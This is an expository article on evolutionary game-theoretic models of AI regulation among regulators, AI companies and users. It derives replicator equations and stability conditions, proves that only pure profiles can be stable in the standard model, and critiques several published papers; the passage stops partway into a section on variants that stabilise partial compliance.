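# What evolutionary game models of multi-party AI regulation can and cannot establish

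## What is a three-party evolutionary game model of AI regulation?

An evolutionary game model is a mathematical model of how behaviour spreads through large groups when their members copy whatever is more successful. Ordinary game theory, which studies situations where each participant's gain depends on what the others do, usually assumes that players can work out their best move in advance. Evolutionary game theory makes the weaker assumption that players try something, see how others in their position are doing, and gradually shift toward the more successful behaviour.

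A three-party model of AI regulation has three groups of players, most often government regulators, companies that build AI systems, and the people who use those systems. The value of each group's choice depends on what the other two do. Regulators can enforce rules, which costs money, or leave companies alone. Companies can spend more to make a system safe or truthful, or they can cut corners. Users, who cannot inspect the system, can rely on it or avoid it. A researcher assigns a number to what each group gains or loses under every combination of choices, writes equations for how the choices shift over time, and looks for states where the choices stop changing. The solution is then used to give policy advice, such as how large a fine has to be before companies stop cutting corners. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) justifies such work on the grounds that most discussion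 of regulatory regimes for AI is qualitative and does not lead to formal predictions.

Each group is a *party*, modelled as a population so large that one member more or less makes no difference, with every member equally likely to meet any member of the other parties. Each party has two *strategies*. The *share* of a party that uses its first strategy is a number between 0 and 1. The three parties' shares, written x, y and z, describe the whole system at any moment. A *payoff* is the number a modeller assigns to what a member gains or loses in one encounter. When a party has only one member in reality, such as a national government, many authors read its share as the probability that it picks the first strategy, which leaves the equations unchanged.

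### Origins in biology and economics

The method began with a question about why animals limit their fighting. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer do not attack a rival that turns away and exposes its side. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why natural selection had not favoured fights to the death. They used a computer to simulate two thousand contests for each possible pairing of five fighting styles and calculated the average payoffs. A style was an *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS) if no rare alternative could do better once most of a population used it. In a population consisting almost entirely of Hawks, which always fight dangerously, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points per contest. A Mouse, which retreats at the first dangerous move, averaged 19.5 against Hawks. Mice would therefore multiply in that population,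 so Hawk was not an ESS.

That test compares payoffs at a single state and leaves out how a population gets there. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied the missing movement. Suppose the users of strategy i multiply at rate r_i, and let s_i stand for their share of the population. Then

s_i' = s_i (r_i − r̄)

where the prime marks the rate of change over time and r̄ is the average growth rate across the population. Put payoff in the place of growth rate and the result is what later authors call the *replicator equation*, or *replicator dynamics*: a strategy's share grows when it pays more than the party's average and shrinks when it pays less. Taylor and Jonker allowed for two mechanisms. Successful individuals may leave more offspring who behave as their parents did, or individuals may simply switch to strategies that are doing well.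 Anyone who applies the equation to companies and regulators relies on switching. They also proved that, under a mild technical condition, every ESS is a stable state of the equation, and they gave an example of a stable state that is not an ESS.

Economists needed something further, because biologists mostly studied one species playing against itself, while markets bring together parties with different roles. Friedman (1991), in *Evolutionary Games in Economics*, set up the theory for several distinct populations and argued that in economic life imitation and learning matter more than genes. His opening example has buyers and sellers of used cars. A buyer can inspect the car or not, and a seller can be honest or cheat. With p for the share of buyers who inspect and q for the share of honest sellers, his payoffs give

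p' = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)

q' = q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

In Friedman's 1991 game between buyers and sellers, inspection spreads when fewer than half the sellers are honest, and honesty spreads when more than half the buyers inspect. Under the replicator equation, the two populations therefore cycle without settling. In a single paragraph, Friedman extended this to a three-party regulation game by adding a population of regulators, who can be active or inactive. He reported that, with plausible payoffs, buyers stop inspecting and the cycle continues between cheating sellers and active regulators.

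### One model, built step by step

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, built a model with all the standard parts and few extras. The parties are AI companies, users and government regulators. Companies generate either real or false information, and x is the share that generates real information. Users either adopt or ignore what the companies produce, and y is the share that adopts it. Regulators either regulate the companies or do not, and z is the share that regulates.

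Thirteen non-negative parameters determine the payoffs. A company that generates real information incurs a cost C1, earns a market return R1 if users adopt its output, and receives a reward F under regulation. A company that generates false information avoids C1, but it loses L1 in reputation if users adopt the information and pays a fine αF under regulation, where α is the ratio of the fine to the reward. A user who adopts incurs an adoption cost C2, then gains V1 if the information is real or loses V2 if it is false. A user who does not adopt loses L2, the value of the useful information missed. A regulator that acts incurs an administrative cost C3 and receives a supervisory benefit Bg, plus a further return R2 when companies produce real information and users adopt it. A regulator that does not act loses Dg because misinformation spreads and public trust erodes.

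Three parties with two strategies each can meet in eight ways, and the payoff table lists them all.

| Regulator | Company | User | Regulator's payoff | Company's payoff | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| regulates | real | adopts | Bg + R2 − C3 | R1 + F − C1 | V1 − C2 |
| regulates | real | ignores | Bg − C3 | F − C1 | −L2 |
| regulates | false | adopts | Bg − C3 | −αF − L1 | −V2 − C2 |
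| regulates | false | ignores | Bg − C3 | −αF | −L2 |
| does not | real | adopts | −Dg | R1 − C1 | V1 − C2 |
| does not | real | ignores | −Dg | −C1 | −L2 |
| does not | false | adopts | −Dg | −L1 | −V2 − C2 |
| does not | false | ignores | −Dg | 0 | −L2 |

Everything that follows is derived from this table, so its smaller assumptions matter. An idle regulator loses Dg in all four of its rows, including the one in which companies tell the truth and users believe them. The reward F and the fine αF appear only in the company's column, so the regulator neither pays the reward nor keeps the fine. *A combined approach of evolutionary game and system dynamics* (Yao, Zhang and Deng, 2025), which models privacy in generative AI, instead counts the subsidy as government spending and the fine as government revenue.

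The next step turns the table into averages. A company meets an adopting user with probability y and an active regulator with probability z, so a truthful company expects

yz(R1 + F − C1) + (1 − y)z(F − C1) + y(1 − z)(R1 − C1) + (1 − y)(1 − z)(−C1)

which simplifies to yR1 + zF − C1. The same sum for a company that generates false information gives −yL1 − zαF. The average over all companies is x times the truthful payoff plus (1 − x) times the untruthful one.

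Now the replicator equation applies. The share of truthful companies changes at a rate equal to x multiplied by the gap between the truthful payoff and the average. Since the average itself contains the truthful payoff with weight x, that gap equals (1 − x) times the difference between the two strategies' payoffs. The difference is yR1 + zF − C1 + yL1 + zαF, and collecting terms yields the equation for companies. Users compare xV1 − (1 − x)V2 − C2 for adopting with −L2 for abstaining, and regulators compare xyR2 + Bg − C3 for acting with −Dg for idling. The whole model is then

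x' = x(1 − x)[y(R1 + L1) + zF(1 + α) − C1]

y' = y(1 − y)[x(V1 + V2) − V2 − C2 + L2]

z' = z(1 − z)[xyR2 + Bg + Dg − C3]

Each square bracket is the advantage of a party's first strategy over its second. The share of the party using the first strategy rises when the bracket is positive and falls when it is negative. The factor in front, x(1 − x) for companies, affects only the speed of change. It is largest when the party splits evenly between the two strategies and zero when all its members use the same one, since there is then no other strategy to copy. A strategy that has died out therefore never returns under these equations.

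The bracket in the first equation contains y and z but not x, so a company's advantage from telling the truth depends on what users and regulators do, not on how many other companies are truthful. The other two brackets also leave out their own party's share. Most models in this literature have this feature, and below, *standard model* means a model that has it. In a model without it, truthful companies might compete for the same readers and so earn less as their number grows.

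In one simulation run, Li and colleagues set Bg = 6, Dg = 5, F = 2, α = 0.5, R1 = 3, R2 = 1, C1 = 10, C2 = 5, C3 = 9, V1 = 2, V2 = 4, L1 = 3 and L2 = 6, and started every party at a share of 0.5. The company bracket is then 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 − 10 = −5.5, and multiplying by 0.25 gives x' = −1.375. After 0.01 units of time, the share of truthful companies falls from 50 to about 48.6 per cent. The user bracket starts at exactly zero but turns negative as soon as truthful companies fall below half, and users begin to leave. The regulator bracket is 2.25, so regulation spreads. A computer repeats such small steps until little changes. This run ends with companies producing falsehoods, users ignoring them, and regulators regulating. Li and colleagues give no calendar length for a unit of time and no unit for the payoffs.

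### Equilibria and the stability test

An *equilibrium* is a state in which all three rates of change are zero. The factors x(1 − x), y(1 − y) and z(1 − z) make this true of the eight states in which every party is unanimous. These states are the corners of a cube with the three shares as coordinates, and each is called a *pure profile*. In the state (1, 1, 1), for example, every company is truthful, every user adopts and every regulator is active. An equilibrium can also be a *mixed profile*, in which at least one party is split between its two strategies. Both strategies must then give that party the same payoff, so its bracket must equal zero.

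An equilibrium means little if a small disturbance would move the system away from it. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) gives the usual definition of local *asymptotic stability*: states near the equilibrium stay near it and converge to it. Modellers test for this with the *Jacobian*, a three-by-three table of the rates at which x', y' and z' change with x, y and z. The table has three *eigenvalues*, numbers whose signs (or the signs of their real parts, if they are complex) show how small disturbances develop. If all three are negative, every small disturbance dies out. If any is positive, some disturbance grows. If none is positive but at least one is zero, the test is inconclusive and the modeller needs further analysis.

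At a corner, every entry off the diagonal of the table is zero. For example, the slope of x' with respect to y is x(1 − x)(R1 + L1), which is zero whenever x is 0 or 1. The three diagonal entries are therefore the eigenvalues. The eigenvalue for companies is (1 − 2x) times the company bracket, which equals the bracket where x = 0 and minus the bracket where x = 1. In both cases, it is what a single company would gain by switching while everyone else stayed put.

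At the corner (1, 1, 1), a truthful company earns R1 + F − C1. If it alone switched to falsehood, it would get −αF − L1. It would lose by switching exactly when F(1 + α) + L1 + R1 is greater than C1, which is also exactly when the eigenvalue C1 − F(1 + α) − L1 − R1 is negative. The same equivalence holds for users and regulators. A corner passes the test for asymptotic stability only if all three eigenvalues are negative, and therefore only if, in each party, a member who switched alone would lose by it.

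Game theorists have an older name for that property, *strict Nash equilibrium*. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which no party can gain by switching alone, and it is strict if any party that switched alone would do worse. Friedman observed that at corners strict Nash equilibrium and dynamic stability normally go together, and not only for the replicator equation. In games between distinct parties, an ESS is also equivalent to a strict Nash equilibrium. In Maynard Smith and Price's animal population, a rare newcomer could tie with the majority and still lose out because newcomers fared badly against one another. A deviating company never plays against other companies, so the majority strategy is safe only if the deviating company does strictly worse against the other two parties. Papers on AI regulation therefore use "ESS" for any state that passes the eigenvalue test.

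Applied to all eight corners, the test gives these conditions for the misinformation model.

| State (x, y, z) | Companies, users, regulators | Stable when |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | false, ignore, idle | L2 < V2 + C2; Bg + Dg < C3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | false, ignore, regulate | F(1 + α) < C1; L2 < V2 + C2; Bg + Dg > C3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | false, adopt, idle | L1 + R1 < C1; L2 > V2 + C2; Bg + Dg < C3 |
| (0, 1, 1) | false, adopt, regulate | F(1 + α) + L1 + R1 < C1; L2 > V2 + C2; Bg + Dg > C3 |
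| (1, 0, 0) | real, ignore, idle | never, since C1 would have to be negative |
| (1, 0, 1) | real, ignore, regulate | F(1 + α) > C1; V1 + L2 < C2; Bg + Dg > C3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | real, adopt, idle | L1 + R1 > C1; V1 + L2 > C2; Bg + Dg + R2 < C3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | real, adopt, regulate | F(1 + α) + L1 + R1 > C1; V1 + L2 > C2; Bg + Dg + R2 > C3 |

The row for (0, 0, 1) differs from the one Li and colleagues published. They give its last condition as Bg + Dg + R2 > C3, but their own equation multiplies R2 by xy, and x and y are both zero at that corner, so R2 drops out. The error doesn't affect the result of the simulation above, because Bg + Dg is 11 and C3 is 9. With those numbers, the eigenvalues at (0, 0, 1) are −7 for companies, −3 for users and −2 for regulators. A small minority of truthful companies would shrink by a factor of about 1,100 in one unit of time.

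Li and colleagues leave the fully mixed state out of their stability analysis because it cannot be asymptotically stable in a model of this kind. The corners (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) can both be stable under the same conditions, for instance when the reward and fine alone fall short of C1 but exceed it once market return and reputation are added. Such a system is *bistable*, or *multistable* if it has more than two stable states, and the state it reaches depends on its starting point. The set of starting points that lead to a given stable state is that state's *basin of attraction*.

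### How a paper of this kind proceeds

Authors build these models in nearly the same order. *Intelligent Construction Technology Adoption Driving Strategy in China*, which models the relations between government, building owner and general contractor, lists the steps in one short passage: assumptions and parameters, payoff table, replicator equations, equilibrium points, and then the Jacobian test.

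The assumptions usually come as a numbered list. One almost always states that the parties have "bounded rationality", meaning that they adjust by trial and comparison because they cannot compute the best choice at once. Another names each party's two strategies. A table of symbols follows, which can be long. Yao and colleagues use 21 parameters besides the three shares. The payoff table, the average payoffs and the replicator equations come next, followed by the eight corners and the inequalities under which each is stable.

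In the second half, researchers simulate the model. They choose a value for every parameter, solve the equations numerically, and plot the three shares against time. Li and colleagues did this in Python, mostly from the starting point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) up to time 10, and took the state at the end of the run as the equilibrium. They then varied one or two parameters at a time to see when the end state changed. Setting the values from data is called *calibration*, but many researchers choose numbers that satisfy the inequalities they want to illustrate, and some mix the two. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripartite Stochastic Evolutionary Game and Simulation Research on User Privacy Protection*, took values from industry reports, policy documents and earlier papers, invented values where these sources didn't help, and had experts review the set.

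The final part is policy advice, which tends to recommend that government raise any parameter whose increase helps satisfy the inequalities for a favourable outcome. Li and colleagues end with five recommendations, including pairing rewards with penalties, cutting the cost of supervision through automated auditing, and setting up public reputation systems for AI companies.

### From pollution control to AI

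Environmental economists had used this sequence for years before anyone applied it to AI. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship among Government, Enterprise, and Public in Environmental Governance*, modelled Chinese enterprises that control their pollution actively or passively, a government that supervises actively or passively, and a public that does or does not report polluters. Their equation for enterprises contains the term y(S + F), where y is the share of active supervision, S is the subsidy for cleaning up and F is the fine for failing to. Li and colleagues' term zF(1 + α) has the same form, with reward plus fine in proportion to active regulation. *Exploring an Efficient Evolutionary Game Model for the Government–Enterprise–Public* applied this form to China's carbon policy, with enterprises that do or do not develop low-carbon technology and a public that does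 or does not buy low-carbon products. A modeller can adapt it to AI by changing the enterprise's possible misconduct and the public's response. Song and colleagues name both environmental governance and AI governance as settings for the same kind of interdependence.

Applications of these models to AI have multiplied since 2024, and they often address privacy in generative AI. In Yao and colleagues' model, the government chooses strict or lax regulation, the company chooses whether to invest in better protection, and users choose whether to disclose personal information. Wang and colleagues use much the same players but let the risk of a leak change over time and add random noise to the replicator equations to represent outside shocks.

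*Multi-Stakeholder Agile Governance Mechanism of AI Based on Credit Entropy* (2025) replaces users, who are a party in most models, with third-party audit institutions. Companies may try to buy a favourable audit, and the government's rewards and penalties depend on a company's compliance record.

Other models examine user trust. Alalawi and colleagues let users trust an AI system or not, developers follow safety rules or ignore them, and regulators enforce the rules or save the expense of doing so. They also describe how copying might happen in a finite population. An individual adopts a randomly chosen peer's strategy with a probability that rises with the gap in their payoffs. *Trust or Check?* (2026) uses the multi-population replicator equation to model how users' trust in AI systems develops. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) adds the media as a possible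 check on developers and gives users four strategies instead of two, some of which involve the media.

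## Why can only pure profiles be stable in the standard model?

Regulation in practice usually ends in partial compliance, where some companies follow a rule, others break it, and inspectors check a fraction of them. The standard model has equilibria of this kind, but none of them is asymptotically stable, whatever payoffs the modeller chooses. Only pure profiles can be asymptotically stable, and only if they are strict Nash equilibria.

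Only pure profiles can be stable in the standard model because, by definition, a party's payoffs do not depend on the mix of strategies within that party. In a single population, a mixture can correct itself. Maynard Smith and Price's Hawks lost heavily to other Hawks, so a surplus of Hawks would shrink. Companies that play only against users and regulators do not affect one another's payoffs in this way. If the share of cheating companies rises by accident, the payoff from cheating stays the same until regulators or users respond, and they respond late.

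### An inspection game

Two parties are enough to show the problem. Firms can violate a rule or comply, and regulators can inspect or stay away. Violating gains a firm 4 but costs it 10 if a regulator inspects. Inspecting costs the regulator 2 and gains it 10 for each violation it catches. With x for the share of firms that violate and y for the share of regulators that inspect, the replicator equations are

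x' = x(1 − x)(4 − 10y)

y' = y(1 − y)(10x − 2)

No corner is stable. If nobody inspects, firms gain by violating, and if all firms violate, regulators gain by inspecting. Once everybody inspects, firms do better to comply, and once all firms comply, inspecting wastes money. The only other equilibrium has both brackets equal to zero, with a violation rate of 20 per cent and an inspection rate of 40 per cent. The regulators' payoffs fix the violation rate, because at 20 per cent they do equally well whether or not they inspect. The firms' payoffs fix the inspection rate in the same way.

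The diagonal entries of the Jacobian, (1 − 2x)(4 − 10y) and (1 − 2y)(10x − 2), are zero at this point because 4 − 10y and 10x − 2 are both zero. The other two entries are −10x(1 − x) = −1.6 and 10y(1 − y) = 2.4. The square of each eigenvalue equals the product of these two entries, −3.84, so the eigenvalues are about ±1.96i. Their real parts are zero, so the eigenvalue test is inconclusive.

A direct calculation settles the question. Under these equations the quantity

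x²(1 − x)⁸y⁴(1 − y)⁶

never changes. Its logarithm changes at the rate (2 − 10x)(4 − 10y) + (4 − 10y)(10x − 2), which is zero everywhere. The quantity is largest at the equilibrium, and the points where it has any given smaller value form a closed loop around the equilibrium. The system therefore stays on the loop where it started. From a start of 50 per cent violation and 50 per cent inspection, violation swings between about 3 and 52 per cent for ever, and inspection between about 14 and 71 per cent.

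Mathematicians call such an equilibrium a *centre*. In the terminology of Cressman and Apaloo's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2016), it is stable but not attracting, meaning that paths that start nearby stay nearby without converging to it. Friedman's market for used cars, in which buyers inspect and sellers cheat, has a centre at 50 per cent for the same reason.

The equilibrium still gives the average over a cycle. The logarithm of x/(1 − x) changes at the rate 4 − 10y and returns to its starting value after each full cycle, so 4 − 10y must average zero and inspection must average 40 per cent. The same argument gives an average violation rate of 20 per cent, whatever the size of the cycle.

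### The proof for three parties

Write the standard model with three parties as

x' = x(1 − x) f(y, z)

y' = y(1 − y) g(x, z)

z' = z(1 − z) h(x, y)

where f, g and h are the brackets, each free of its own party's share. At an equilibrium inside the cube, where all three parties are mixed, f, g and h are all zero. The diagonal entries of the Jacobian are (1 − 2x)f, (1 − 2y)g and (1 − 2z)h, so they are zero too. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. Here they add up to zero, and so they cannot all have negative real parts.

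Either some eigenvalue then has a positive real part, which makes the equilibrium unstable, or all the real parts are zero, which leaves the test inconclusive. With three parties the inconclusive case is rare. A three-by-three table of real numbers always has at least one real eigenvalue. If all real parts are zero, that eigenvalue is zero, and this requires the payoffs to satisfy an exact equation. In Li and colleagues' misinformation model, the product of the three eigenvalues at a fully mixed state is

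x(1 − x)F(1 + α) · y(1 − y)(V1 + V2) · z(1 − z)xR2

This is positive as long as the fine, the user's stakes and the regulator's extra return are all positive. A zero eigenvalue is then impossible, and the fully mixed state, if it exists, is unstable, so Li and colleagues were right to set it aside.

A complete proof still has to cover the exceptions, and the inspection game shows why: its eigenvalues also add up to zero, and that alone did not reveal whether paths close in on the equilibrium. The remedy is to divide all three equations by the same positive quantity, xyz(1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z). Inside the cube this changes how fast the system moves along a path but not the path itself. The equations become

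x' = f(y, z) / [yz(1 − y)(1 − z)]

y' = g(x, z) / [xz(1 − x)(1 − z)]

z' = h(x, y) / [xy(1 − x)(1 − y)]

Now x' does not depend on x, y' does not depend on y, and z' does not depend on z. The *divergence* of a system is the sum of the slopes of x' with respect to x, y' with respect to y, and z' with respect to z. It measures how fast a small cloud of starting points grows or shrinks in volume as the points move. Here all three slopes are zero everywhere, so the divergence is zero and every cloud keeps its volume.

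If an interior equilibrium were asymptotically stable, a small enough ball of starting points around it would eventually lie entirely within a ball of half the radius, which has an eighth of the volume. That is impossible because the volume stays constant, so no interior equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The same argument rules out an attracting cycle inside the cube, so although paths can circle, nearby paths cannot all converge to one loop.

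On a *face* of the cube, one party is unanimous and the other two are mixed. A strategy that has died out never returns, so a path that starts on a face stays there, and the two mixed parties play a two-party game. The volume argument applies to that game after division by x(1 − x)y(1 − y), or the matching product for whichever parties are mixed. At an equilibrium where both are mixed, two of the three eigenvalues are plus and minus the square root of the product of two slopes, as in the inspection game. If that product is positive, one eigenvalue is positive and the equilibrium is a *saddle*, which paths approach from some directions and leave in others. If the product is negative, the equilibrium is a centre. The third eigenvalue is what a member of the unanimous party would gain by switching. If the equilibrium is a centre and this gain is negative, the party stays unanimous while the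 other two circle.

On an *edge*, two parties are unanimous and one is mixed. The mixed party's bracket depends only on the other two parties' shares, which are fixed, so it is constant along the edge. If it is not zero, the edge has no equilibrium between its corners. If it is zero, every point on the edge is an equilibrium. The system then has no tendency to return after a small shock moves it along the edge.

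The inspection game has such a line if inspection is free. The regulators' bracket is then 10x, which is zero once violation has disappeared, so the inspection rate stops changing. Any inspection rate above 40 per cent can persist, and the starting point determines which one the system reaches. If the rate later drifts below 40 per cent, violation returns.

That leaves the corners, where each eigenvalue is what one party would gain by switching strategy alone. If all three are negative, the corner is a strict Nash equilibrium and is asymptotically stable. If any is positive, the corner is unstable. In the standard model, a zero eigenvalue also rules out asymptotic stability, though elsewhere it would call for further analysis. It means that one party is indifferent between its strategies at the corner, and therefore along the whole edge where only that party's strategy varies. Every point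 on that edge is then an equilibrium, so the corner cannot be asymptotically stable. A state of the standard model is therefore asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

### Where the theorem comes from

The result is much older than its use in AI regulation. In 1980, Reinhard Selten proved a version without equations of motion for contests in which each animal knows its role, such as owner or intruder. Schlag (1994), in *Evolution in Partnership Games, an Equivalence Result*, summarises the finding that evolutionarily stable strategies and strict Nash equilibria are the same thing in such contests. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, state the equivalence for games with any number of players.

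The volume argument came soon after Selten's. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, trace it to a 1983 paper by Eshel and Akin and to their own later books. They credit Ritzberger and Weibull (1995) with extending it from two parties to any number. They also warn that other results about two-party games fail with three or more parties, because payoffs then involve products of shares.

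Song, Pan and He (2024), in *Study on the interior equilibrium point of a special class*, analyzed some of the three-party exceptions where the eigenvalue test is inconclusive. They used the same divisor to show that the divergence is zero. In one of their examples, the brackets are f = 2y − 1 for the first party, g = −(2x − 1)(2z − 1) for the second and h = (2x − 1)(2y − 1) for the third. All three are zero when y = z = 0.5, whatever x is, so these points form a line of equilibria through the middle of the cube. At x = 0.7 on this line, the eigenvalues are 0 and ±0.2i. They proved that paths near such a point are closed loops, and plotted two, starting from (0.7, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.4). A companion paper, *Stability analysis of evolutionary dynamics* (2024), covers the faces and edges.

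Some theorists have looked for definitions under which a mixed state could count as evolutionarily stable. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) compares the candidates. If a stable state must outperform newcomers in every party, or in the sum over all parties, only pure profiles qualify. A looser definition requires only that no joint deviation benefit both parties at once. The 20–40 state of the inspection game meets it, because any joint change that raises the firms' payoff lowers the regulators'. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that paths starting near an interior state of this looser kind stay near it but do not converge to it. The looser definition therefore does not help papers on AI regulation, whose ESS has to pass the eigenvalue test.

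### What a larger fine does

In the inspection game, a larger fine reduces inspection and leaves violation unchanged, which is a well-known and awkward result. Suppose the penalty for a firm that inspectors catch doubles from 10 to 20 and nothing else changes. The firms' bracket becomes 4 − 20y, which is zero at 20 per cent inspection, half the previous rate. The regulators' bracket is still 10x − 2, which is zero at 20 per cent violation, as before.

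| Change to the game | Violation at the mixed equilibrium | Inspection at the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% |
| Firm's penalty doubles, to 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Firm's penalty and regulator's gain per catch both double | 10% | 20% |
| Cost of inspecting halves, to 1 | 10% | 40% |
| Firm's gain from violating halves, to 2 | 20% | 20% |

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument in 1989. He said that people who expect harsher penalties to reduce crime commit a "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" by treating the chance of being caught as a fixed fact of nature, although the police choose how much to enforce and will enforce less if crime falls.

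Because the standard model cycles, the argument applies to averages and not to what happens immediately after the change. If the system is at the old equilibrium when the fine doubles, the firms' bracket drops from 0 to −4 and violation falls to about 4 per cent. With less to catch, inspectors withdraw, and violation climbs to about 49 per cent before it falls again. The average over each loop is still 20 per cent, so an evaluation that stopped at the low point would greatly overstate the fine's effect.

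In a 1990 reply to Tsebelis, William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook questioned whether a single encounter between two players was enough to support his conclusion. The game itself raises further objections, including one about the size of the penalty. If an inspected firm loses only 3, firms do better by violating even when every regulator inspects, so all firms violate. Raising the penalty from 3 to 10 cuts average violation from 100 to 20 per cent. Tsebelis's result applies only to penalties that already exceed the gain from violating.

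Another objection is that a regulator may be able to commit to an inspection rate. If regulators inspect 45 per cent of the time regardless of what they find, the firms' bracket stays at −0.5 and violation dies out. With the doubled fine, any fixed rate above 20 per cent is enough, so raising the fine does reduce the cost of full compliance. An agency that publishes an inspection schedule and keeps to it is closer to this case than to one in which inspections respond to violations. A later section covers laboratory tests of the argument with human subjects.

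In models of AI regulation, the effect of a fine depends on what the regulator gains from catching a violation, which papers rarely discuss. In Yao and colleagues' privacy model, the fine counts as government revenue, so a larger fine also makes supervision more attractive, as in the table's third row. Li and colleagues' regulators get nothing from a fine, and the benefit of regulating does not rise when companies produce more falsehoods. Tsebelis's effect cannot arise in their model because no party has a reason to relax when compliance improves. Their advice to pair rewards with penalties depends on these assumptions about the regulator's payoffs.

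### Models with no stable corner

The theorem rules out stable mixed states, but it doesn't guarantee a stable corner. In the inspection game, all four corners are saddles. The eigenvalues are 4 and −2 where no firm violates and no regulator inspects, −4 and 8 where all firms violate and no regulator inspects, 6 and −8 where all firms violate and all regulators inspect, and −6 and 2 where no firm violates and all regulators inspect. A modeller who tested only the corners would find no ESS and would miss the model's definite predictions about cycles and averages.

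Zheng (2023), in *The Criteria of Chinese Regulatory Framework on Artificial Intelligence*, reports a cycle in a model of AI regulation involving the government, third-party institutions such as industry associations, and AI companies. The government and third parties can each regulate or not, and companies can comply or operate illegally. In one simulation starting from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), government regulation rose to a steady level near 100 per cent while third-party regulation and company compliance kept rising and falling. Zheng concluded that the government need not keep increasing its spending on regulation, since the other two parties fluctuate whatever it does.

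Zheng's own formulas do not produce this cycle. For the corner where government and third parties regulate and companies comply, they give the eigenvalues C2 − I1 + I2, C1 − U1 + U2 and W2 − W1 − F2. The letters stand for the three parties' costs, benefits and fines. At the values in that simulation, the eigenvalues are −1, −3 and −3, so the corner is a strict Nash equilibrium.

It also attracts every path that starts inside the cube. At these values, the government's advantage from regulating is at least 3 and the third parties' advantage is at least 1, whatever the other parties do, so both shares can only rise. Companies cut compliance at first, as Zheng reports, but once nearly everybody regulates, they gain 3 by complying and their share rises to 1.

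The fluctuations in the plot probably come from a factor missing from the printed equation for companies. The equations for the government and the third parties contain this factor, the usual one that stops a share at 1. The published eigenvalues are calculated as if the equation for companies contained it too. Without it, the share of compliant companies can grow past 100 per cent. Third parties then lose by regulating and withdraw, companies lose by complying, and the two shares cycle around a point with 57 per cent third-party regulation and 112.5 per cent compliance.

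Zheng also calls the mixed equilibrium stable because two of its eigenvalues have negative real parts. At a fully mixed state the eigenvalues add up to zero, so if two have negative real parts, the third must be positive, and the state is unstable.

The pattern that Zheng reported is possible in this model, though at other payoffs. If the third parties' operating benefit from regulating, I1, falls from 8 to 6, with the missing factor restored and everything else unchanged, full regulation with full compliance is no longer stable, because a third party gains 1 by ceasing to regulate. None of the other seven corners is stable either. The face where the government always regulates has an equilibrium with 57 per cent third-party regulation and 87.5 per cent compliance, and its eigenvalues are about −3.54 and ±1.22i. After a disturbance, government regulation returns to 100 per cent, while the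 rates of third-party regulation and compliance cycle indefinitely.

Even so, Zheng's advice to government would not follow, because government regulation contributes to the payoffs that keep the cycle where it is. Removing that regulation would lower the third parties' reward for regulating and the companies' reward for complying.

### Leaving mixed equilibria out

Many papers treat pure profiles as the only equilibria. *Ecosystem simulation* (2026), a three-party model of how software businesses become platforms, sets the three rates of change to zero and lists eight equilibria, all pure, although the same step can also yield mixed equilibria. Song, Pan and He criticise applied three-party papers for checking only pure strategies and warn that this may miss important conclusions.

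Other authors look for stable mixed states that cannot exist. Song and Song (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics of a four-stakeholder ecosystem for misinformation governance on short-video platforms*, model platforms, media, users and regulators, and report one stable corner. They then drew 200 random sets of parameters within 30 per cent of their baseline and searched each for a fully mixed equilibrium. They found such an equilibrium in 43 of the sets. It was a saddle in 32 of them, and the eigenvalue test was inconclusive in the other 11. Song and Song attribute the absence of a stable mixed state to their particular payoffs, not to a general property of games between distinct parties.

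They are right that the result is not general, since models outside the standard class can have stable mixed states (see the next section). But their own model is a standard one with four parties. No party's bracket contains that party's own share, so the volume argument covers all 43 cases, including the 11 that the eigenvalues left open, and would do so for any payoffs. They also ran simulations from 100 starting points around each of two corners with a zero eigenvalue, but both corners also had a positive eigenvalue, which already made them unstable.

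Omitting mixed states did not harm their main result. At the baseline values they found no fully mixed equilibrium, and all 1,296 of their starting points led to the same corner. Omission is also harmless if one party's bracket keeps the same sign throughout the cube. All members of that party eventually choose the same strategy, so the modeller can fix its share and examine the smaller remaining game. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the regulators' bracket is never below 2, so all regulators end up regulating. Companies then always lose by telling the truth, and once they all lie, users lose by adopting. Every interior starting point therefore leads to the same end state.

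The signs of the slopes in Li and colleagues' equations also imply that a stable state exists. Truthful companies make adoption and regulation more attractive, and adoption and regulation make truth more attractive. No party's first strategy becomes less attractive when another party switches to its own first strategy. If every party starts with its second strategy and switches to its first whenever it would gain, no later switch by another party gives it a reason to switch back. After at most three switches, nobody wants to change. Barring exact ties, the corner they reach is a strict Nash equilibrium, so the model always has at least one stable state.

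A cycle needs opposing incentives, as when violations attract inspectors and inspections deter violations. In a model with such incentives, leaving out the mixed equilibria can remove the whole prediction. Even when there are stable pure profiles, an unstable mixed equilibrium may lie on the boundary between their basins of attraction, and leaving it out then hides where the outcome changes.

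## Which changes to the model make partial compliance stable?

Only pure profiles can be stable under the standard model's equations, but modest changes to those equations remove this restriction. The model can let a party's payoffs depend on the share of its own members choosing each strategy, let members sometimes choose at random, or make the populations finite. These changes work through different mechanisms and lead to conflicting predictions about the effect of a larger fine.

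### A fine that rises with violation

Hofbauer and Sigmund show that a single population with two strategies settles at a mixture, from any mixed starting point, if each strategy's payoff falls as it spreads. The standard model does not include this decline in payoffs.

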